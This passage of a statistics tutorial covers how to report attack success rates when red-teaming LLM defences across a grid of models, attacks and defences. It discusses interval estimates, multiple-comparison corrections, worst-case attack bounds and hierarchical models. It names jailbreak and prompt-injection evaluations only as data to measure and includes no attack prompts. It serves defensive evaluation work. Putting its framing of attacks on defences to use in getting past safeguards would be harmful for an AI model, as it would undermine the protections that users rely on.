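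Defences 2 and 5 both blocked the attack in all 20 screening trials, but 20 trials are too few to show that they are equally good. Either defence's true attack success rate could be as high as 16%, so the interval for the difference between them runs from −16 to +16 points. If both had blocked the attack in all of 200 trials, the interval would run from −2 to +2 points, and they would be equivalent within 5 points.

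These two cells also show why "not retested" should be separate from "inconclusive". The most promising defences in the table have no verdict because the team was looking for successful attacks and ran its confirmatory trials elsewhere. Labelling them inconclusive would suggest that they had been properly tested without a clear result.

### How recent papers word uncertain results

Some papers from 2026 are careful about small differences. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested attacks on models that read images, with 100 trials per cell. Their attack scored 97% against GPT-5 and 85% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, both one point above the best competitor. They note that the intervals overlap substantially and advise caution about 1-point margins at this sample size. If the samples are treated as independent, the interval for the difference on Gemini runs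 from −9 to +11 points. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rates were 70% and 20%, and there they rightly claim a strong advantage. However, the caution appears in an appendix, while the main text reports only that their attack has the highest success rate on all three models.

*PACE* (2026), a study of a defence for agents, calls the rates in its tables descriptive and says it will not describe a difference as statistically significant without the corresponding test. This is a good rule for unplanned comparisons in a grid.

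Other cautious phrases are less helpful. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) presents the rates in its smallest cells as "ordinal rather than precise". One of these cells has 8 cases in 35, with an interval from 12% to 39%. With so few responses, the ranking of the cells is uncertain too.

Rahman and Kim are cautious about ranking conditions but less careful when an absence of difference supports their argument. They conclude that their agent's confidentiality policy does "almost nothing" because the intervals around the success rates, 32% with the policy and 38% without it, overlap. But the result is inconclusive. If all the trials were independent, the interval for the difference would run from −4 to +16 points, so the policy could be preventing nearly a third of the successes that would occur without it.

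Using a cautious verb such as "suggest" doesn't solve the problem. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* classified 63 interpretations of non-significant results in article abstracts. It counted 18 as claims of no effect and 45 as more cautious, but one of the cautious ones was that the results "suggest capuchin monkeys do not engage in indirect reciprocity". Readers learn the authors' opinion from this, but not how large an effect the study could have missed. Gringras reports a non-significant difference of 1 point better, adding that "we do not establish equivalence".

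### Model sentences and table columns

For the comparisons in the example, a report could use sentences like these:

- *Lower:* "Defence 3 reduced the success rate of attack 5 on model 2 by 12 points (95% interval 4 to 20)."
- *Equivalent:* "Defence 1 changed the success rate by less than 5 points, the margin we set in advance."
- *Inconclusive:* "We could not determine whether defence 4 has an effect. The data are compatible with a 12-point reduction and with a 2-point increase."
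- *Not retested:* "Attack 5 failed in all 20 screening trials behind defence 2. We did not retest this cell."
- *Ranking:* "Attack A succeeded more often than attack C. We could not determine where attack B ranks."

The sentence reporting an inconclusive result gives both ends of the interval to show what effects the test could have missed. Phrases such as "comparable to the baseline" or "no measurable effect" omit that range, and many readers will take them to mean equivalence.

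The table of defences above can serve as a template. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections, uses a similar layout, with each defence's ASR, interval, counts and difference from no defence. A staged test also needs a column for the stage, so that readers don't treat a rate from 20 trials as equally reliable to one from 200. Readers can use the counts to recalculate everything else, including the verdict under a different margin.

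### Does the label hide useful evidence?

A one-word verdict can make results look more different than they are. If the attack had succeeded 65 times behind defence 4 instead of 70, and the five additional failures had all been on prompts that succeeded without the defence, the verdict would have been "lower", though the evidence would hardly have changed. *Dealing with insufficient research evidence*, a guide for health policymakers, makes the same criticism of statistical significance, whose 5% cut-off is arbitrary.

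The label also doesn't show which way the evidence points. With a flat prior, the probability that defence 4 lowers the success rate at least slightly is roughly 92%, leaving aside drift and judge errors. If the defence takes no extra resources and doesn't harm ordinary answers, using it is a reasonable bet.

Some critics want to abandon such categories. *Statistical significance and its critics* discusses a call in *Nature* to retire the concept of statistical significance, partly because people treat non-significant results as proof of no effect. The paper argues that researchers should keep the concept and explain why this inference is a fallacy.

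That reply also works for verdicts in a grid, as long as the estimates stay in the table. The label limits what the team claims, and anyone who has to make a decision can still use the estimate and its interval. A fixed rule for applying the label also keeps authors from describing a 5-point reduction as promising when it favours their own defence and as noise when it favours a competitor's.

### When to run more trials

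An inconclusive cell is worth more trials if a clear verdict would change a decision and the team can run enough of them. Defence 4 meets neither condition. It is already unacceptable at 35%, and detecting a true 5-point reduction with 80% power would take about 780 prompts, or more than four hours for the two cells. Few sets of harmful requests contain that many distinct prompts.

Testing defences 2 and 5 further is a much better use of the time. Running 200 new trials in each takes 67 minutes and could show that one or both keep the success rate below 10%. The team would have to fix the sample size before these trials begin and report them as an addition to the original plan.

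A modest increase in sample size can make a large difference when the first sample was very small. A demonstration by Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting support tickets on 20 test items. The package could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of repeated samples of that size, but in 97% of samples with 80 items.

More trials of the same kind don't help if the uncertainty comes from another source. *Ajar* scored one defence three times on identical input and got 0.111, 0.136 and 0.096, where lower is better. The four main defences it ran with the same model differed by less than that, scoring from 0.081 to 0.111. After about a quarter of the tests in each task, adding more barely changed the scores, because most of them repeated a decision the defence had already made. To tell those defences apart, a team would need more tasks and more reruns of the full evaluation.

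## Making many comparisons in one grid

Each verdict so far came from a single comparison, but the 288-cell example compares 240 defended cells with their baselines. If none of the defences had any effect, about 12 of those comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level, and about six of them would favour the defence. A team that reported only those six would appear to have found six working combinations.

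The number of tests depends on the claims a team wants to make, so the team has to count its claims before choosing a correction. Comparing every cell with every other cell would take 41,328 tests. Even Arawjo's example grid of eight models and five prompts has 780 pairs.

### Family-wise error and false discovery rates

Suppose a team claims $R$ differences, of which $V$ are false. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making any false claim, $P(V\ge 1)$. The false discovery rate is the average share of claims that are false, $E(V/R)$, with the share set to zero if the team makes no claims. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed this measure because in many studies one error among many correct findings does little harm. If no defence works, the two rates are equal, because every claim is then false. If some defences work, the false discovery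 rate is usually lower.

With $m$ independent 5% tests and no real differences, the family-wise error rate is $1-0.95^m$, which is 23% for five tests, 64% for 20 and almost 100% for 240. The US FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) applies the same arithmetic to drug trials, where the chance of wrongly finding a benefit rises from 2.5% with one measure of a drug's effect to about 22% with ten independent measures.

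Comparisons within a grid are correlated, partly because five defences share each baseline. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The six pairwise tests produced at least one false difference in 19% of 2,000 repetitions, against 26% expected for independent tests. Correlation leaves the average number of false differences in the example at 12 but makes them cluster, so some grids will have hardly any and others far more than 12.

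### Three corrections applied to five p-values

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of claims, so with five claims each p-value must be at most 0.01. The procedure in Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with

$$\frac{0.05}{m-k+1}.$$

It stops at the first p-value that fails, and the team makes no claim for that p-value or any larger one. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead starts from the largest p-value and finds the highest rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$. The team then claims the difference at that rank and all those with smaller p-values. The table shows the threshold for each p-value and whether the team can make the claim.

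| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010, yes | 0.010, yes | 0.010, yes |
| 0.011 | 0.010, no | 0.0125, yes | 0.020, yes |
| 0.020 | 0.010, no | 0.0167, no | 0.030, yes |
| 0.045 | 0.010, no | 0.025, no | 0.040, no |
| 0.300 | 0.010, no | 0.050, no | 0.050, no |

Without a correction, the team would claim four differences. Bonferroni leaves one, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg three.

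Holm's procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni but has the same guarantee. Suppose two of the five defences do nothing. When the procedure reaches the first of these two, it has passed at most the three defences that work, so the threshold is at most 0.05/2 = 0.025. The chance that either useless defence has a p-value that low is at most 5%. The argument works for any number of useless defences and doesn't require independent tests. Holm concludes that researchers should use the procedure wherever they now use Bonferroni for testing. In one of Holm's examples with ten tests, the chance of detecting both of two moderate effects rose from 44% with Bonferroni to 57% with Holm's procedure.

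Some software prints adjusted p-values, which the reader compares with 0.05. For Holm, the adjusted values in the table are 0.020, 0.044, 0.060, 0.090 and 0.300. An adjusted value can never be smaller than the one before it, so results with different raw p-values sometimes share an adjusted value. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python package for comparing models, reports an adjusted p-value of 0.065 for three pairs of models, although the evidence for a difference isn't equally strong in each pair.

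### Corrections for confirmatory claims and for screens

Holm's procedure suits the confirmatory run because a reader may act on any one of the claims. If the team reports 20 differences with a false discovery rate of 5%, about one may be false, and a reader who installs a defence because of the false claim gets no benefit from the other 19 being right.

The false discovery rate also depends on which other claims are in the list. If the team added ten comparisons in which the defence obviously works, the p-value of 0.045 in the table would pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because its threshold would rise to 0.047. Under Holm, the ten obvious results would pass first, and the other five would keep their original thresholds.

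A screen can let through some false leads because the next stage will expose them. Benjamini and Hochberg suggest their method for screening, where too many false leads would burden the confirmatory phase. A team looking for defences that work could use it to promote cells at a false discovery rate of, for example, 20%. Their proof assumes independent tests, so the rate is approximate in a grid with shared baselines. The method is less suitable for finding attacks that survive a defence, because it limits the share of duds among the promoted cells but doesn't limit how many working attacks are dropped.

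The choice of correction can decide a study's main conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of two heart attack treatments that had compared 15 outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. Nine outcomes had p-values below 0.05, including mortality at 0.0095, and the original researchers concluded that one treatment saved more lives. The Bonferroni correction leaves three significant differences, excluding mortality, while the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure leaves four, including mortality.

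Arawjo simulated eleven ways of handling multiple p-values in small evaluations. Benjamini-Hochberg detected the most real differences, but Arawjo does not recommend it when the aim is to avoid any false claim. For that aim, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure, which resamples the data to account for correlations between tests, for samples of 30 items or more. Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure for smaller samples and whenever any condition has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome, as is often the case in defended cells with few successful attacks. Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm by using logical links between comparisons (if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C). Comparisons of several defences with one baseline have no such links, so the two procedures are identical there and a small team can use Holm.

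Holm's method is more lenient than Bonferroni's for tests, but not for confidence intervals. If all the intervals in a set must contain their true values at once with 95% probability, each has to be as wide as Bonferroni would make it, or very slightly narrower with the Šidák formula that Arawjo recommends. For 20 claims, each interval needs a confidence level of about 99.7%, which makes it roughly 1.5 times as wide as a 95% interval. A simple solution is to print ordinary 95% intervals, label them as such, and put Holm-adjusted p-values beside the planned claims.

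### How staging reduces the correction

In the example, a staged test might end with 20 comparisons, each between a defended cell and its baseline. The team needs to correct only for these 20 because the screening pass used different trials. Each useless defence has a 5% chance of passing an ordinary test on the new data, regardless of how the screen selected it, and Holm's procedure limits the chance that at least one of them passes to 5%.

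The table shows how much this helps when a defence lowers the success rate from 20% to 10%. It uses the normal approximation and the Bonferroni threshold, which Holm's method also applies to the smallest p-value.

| Claims corrected together | Threshold | Power with 200 trials per cell | Trials per cell for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 81% | about 200 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 60% | about 290 |
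| 20 | 0.0025 | 42% | about 370 |
| 240 | 0.0002 | 19% | about 520 |

Staging more than doubles the power compared with correcting for the whole grid, but 200 trials per cell are still too few for 20 claims about effects of this size. A team that needs to detect such effects would have to plan fewer claims or run more trials. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, builds corrections into the sample-size formula in the same way. For Kotawala's 40 model comparisons from a public leaderboard, a Bonferroni correction multiplies the required sample by 2.1. Even without the correction, 11 of the 40 gaps between models were too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% power.

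Correcting for only the selected comparisons is not enough if the team selects and tests them on the same data. Suppose it runs all 240 comparisons, picks the 20 smallest p-values and corrects for 20. If none of the defences work and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 45%. Pooling the screening and confirmatory trials causes the same problem.

### What counts as a family

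A family is the set of claims that a team corrects together. In the earlier example, defence 3 lowered the success rate of attack 5 on model 2 by 12 points, and the mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0026. If the family is the three defences retested against this attack, the first threshold is 0.0167 and the claim passes easily. If the family is all 20 planned claims, the first threshold is 0.0025, and the claim passes only if another claim passes before it. A team that chooses the family after seeing this p-value can therefore influence whether the claim passes.

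Benjamini and Hochberg argue that controlling the family-wise error rate matters when one false result would probably make the overall conclusion wrong. This helps decide which comparisons to group into a family. If a paper recommends whichever defences passed, all the comparisons that could have led to a recommendation belong in the same family. A paper that draws separate conclusions can use a smaller family for each, but this only controls the error rate within each family. With four independent families of five claims, and each family's error rate controlled at 5%, the chance of at least one false claim somewhere in the paper is up to 19%.

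Under the FDA guidance, drug companies should name their main and secondary outcomes, and every planned analysis of them, before the trial. A similar order works for a grid, with a short list of main claims, a second family for the remaining planned comparisons, and everything else labelled exploratory. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives each experiment and outcome its own family, some with 5 to 15 tests. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects its 16 main results together and puts 24 robustness checks in a separate family. Seven of the 16 main results were significant before Holm's correction and six after.

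The family also includes comparisons that the team ran but did not write about. *evalci* ranks nine models and discusses only the eight adjacent pairs, but it corrects for all 36 pairs because the ranking depends on all of them.

Mark Rubin, a professor at Durham University, argues that researchers often correct for multiple comparisons unnecessarily. The correction controls the risk of wrongly concluding that at least one of several effects exists, a claim that researchers often don't make. If they instead draw a separate conclusion about each effect, Rubin argues, they don't need to adjust. This is reasonable for a claim that the team names in advance and reports with equal prominence whatever the result. It is much less convincing for the usual paper on a grid, which puts the successful comparisons in the abstract and the others in an appendix. The more claims the team tested, the more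 false ones will be in that abstract.

Some claims need no correction under either view. To show that a defence lowers the success rate of all eight attacks, the team needs a significant result for every attack. One lucky result isn't enough, so each test can use the ordinary 5% level. A claim that the defence works against at least one of the eight does need a correction.

Corrections for multiple comparisons account only for chance. With 200 trials per cell, the useless defence that looked effective because of judge errors would have a p-value of about 0.002, which is below even the corrected threshold for 20 claims.

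### The overlap rule as a substitute

Claiming a difference only when two confidence intervals don't overlap can still produce false claims in a large grid. For independent cells with equal standard errors, this rule corresponds to a p-value threshold of about 0.006, so 240 comparisons with no real differences produce 1.3 false claims on average. For 20 such comparisons, the average is 0.11, and the chance of at least one false claim is about 11% if the tests are independent. The rule keeps that chance near 5% only for up to about nine comparisons.

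The rule's strictness also changes with the design. When cells share prompts, it can be stricter than a Bonferroni correction for the entire grid, which is far too cautious for 20 claims. The rule doesn't depend on the number of claims, so it matches the correction a team needs only by coincidence.

### The worst case over attacks

People who deploy a defence often want to know how it performs against the strongest attack. The highest ASR observed among the tested attacks overestimates the strongest attack's true ASR on average, because picking the highest result favours results that are high by chance. If eight attacks all have a true rate of 10%, the highest observed rate will average 20% with 20 trials per attack and 13% with 200. This is the winner's curse again, and it makes a defence look worse when the team tests more attacks, even if the additional attacks are no stronger.

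Zhang and colleagues distinguish the question of which candidate looked best in one sample from the question of how well that winner would perform on new data. The second question fits an attacker who tries eight attacks, picks the most successful and uses it on new requests. To answer it, the team should choose the attack on one set of prompts and measure its success rate on another. This gives an unbiased estimate of that attack's success rate, but it may understate the highest true rate among the eight, because the chosen attack may not be the strongest.

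For a cautious upper bound on the strongest attack's success rate, the team can calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit for each attack and take the highest. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the bound can be too low only if the strongest attack's own limit is too low. If each of the eight attacks fails in all 200 of its trials, the strongest probably succeeds less than 1.5% of the time. But if the team retested only three of the eight, the other five have just 20 screening trials each. Even with no successes, their upper limit is about 14%, and that becomes the bound for the defence.

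The share of prompts broken by at least one attack measures how many harmful requests would get through if someone tried every attack on each of them. Suppose one attack succeeds on 40% of prompts behind defence X, and the other seven succeed only on some of the same prompts. The highest true ASR and the share broken by at least one attack are both 40%. Behind defence Y, each attack succeeds on 12% of prompts, independently of the others. The highest true ASR is 12%, but at least one attack breaks 64% of the prompts. Defence Y is therefore better against someone who relies on a single attack, but worse against someone who tries all eight.

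To calculate this share, the team must run every attack on the same prompts. It then records whether any attack broke each prompt, which gives one result per prompt and allows a Wilson interval. Because the list of attacks is fixed, selection doesn't inflate the share, but the share does depend on how many attacks are on the list. Judge errors also accumulate across attacks. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of responses, a perfect defence tested against eight attacks would appear to fail on about 15% of prompts. As with any best-of-many score, the fair comparison is the plain request repeated as many times as there are attacks, here eight.

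### Hierarchical models

Corrections make it harder to claim a difference but leave the estimates as they are. A hierarchical model changes the estimates themselves. It treats the true rates of all the cells as draws from a common distribution, which the team estimates from the whole grid, and pulls each cell's rate towards the centre of that distribution. In the simplest version, a Beta distribution with mean $M$ has the same weight as $K$ extra trials, and the estimate for a cell with $k$ successes in $n$ trials is

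$$\frac{k+KM}{n+K}.$$

If the average rate is 10% and $K$ is 20, a cell with no successes in 20 trials gets an estimate of 5% instead of 0%, and a cell with three successes gets 12.5% instead of 15%. When the assumed distribution is right, these estimates are as accurate on average as raw rates from 40 trials per cell. They also remove the winner's curse on average, because the most extreme rates move furthest toward the average rate.

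A grid needs a richer version, because some attacks are stronger than others and some models weaker. A common choice is

$$\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}=\mu+a_{\text{model}}+b_{\text{attack}}+c_{\text{defence}}+\varepsilon_{\text{cell}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{cell}}$ allows a single cell to depart from what its model, attack and defence would predict. The model pulls each cell towards that prediction and can even estimate cells with no trials.

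A real exception can look like noise, so its estimate is pulled too far towards the rest of the grid. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 60% against one defence, in a grid where most rates are near 10%, and the screen records 12 successes in 20 trials. The simple version with $K=20$ gives an estimate of 35%, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 50%, which excludes the true rate. The raw Wilson interval, 39% to 78%, contains it. A distribution with heavier tails pulls such cells in less, but with few trials the result depends heavily on the distribution chosen. Attack grids contain exceptions of this size, such as the Adaptive attack's near-total failure on Llama 2 in Luo and Han's results.

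Leaving a term out of the model can also distort the uncertainty. Mandujano Reyes used a related mixed model to compare six language models on 1,497 shared questions. It shares information across questions but does not adjust the language models' average scores. A first version allowed for differences between subjects but not between individual questions, and gave a standard error of 0.0157 for a difference between two language models. Adding a term for individual questions reduced this to 0.0130. Of the 15 differences, five were significant in separate paired tests and three remained so after Holm's correction. The full mixed model supported two of those three, while the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes also found that such mixed models can fail on weakly clustered success-or-failure data by estimating that there is no clustering.

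Using a hierarchical model does not automatically remove the need to correct for multiple comparisons. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* also applies Holm's procedure to its hierarchical models, with the same families as for its other tests.

For a small team, the model is most useful between the screening and confirmatory stages. Its estimates are a more realistic basis for ranking cells than the raw screening rates. A cell far from its predicted rate is a good candidate for promotion to the confirmatory run, which can show whether the result was a fluke or the kind of exception the team is looking for. If the attack from the example succeeds in 120 of 200 new trials, the raw interval is 53% to 67%, and even the simple model's estimate rises to 55%.
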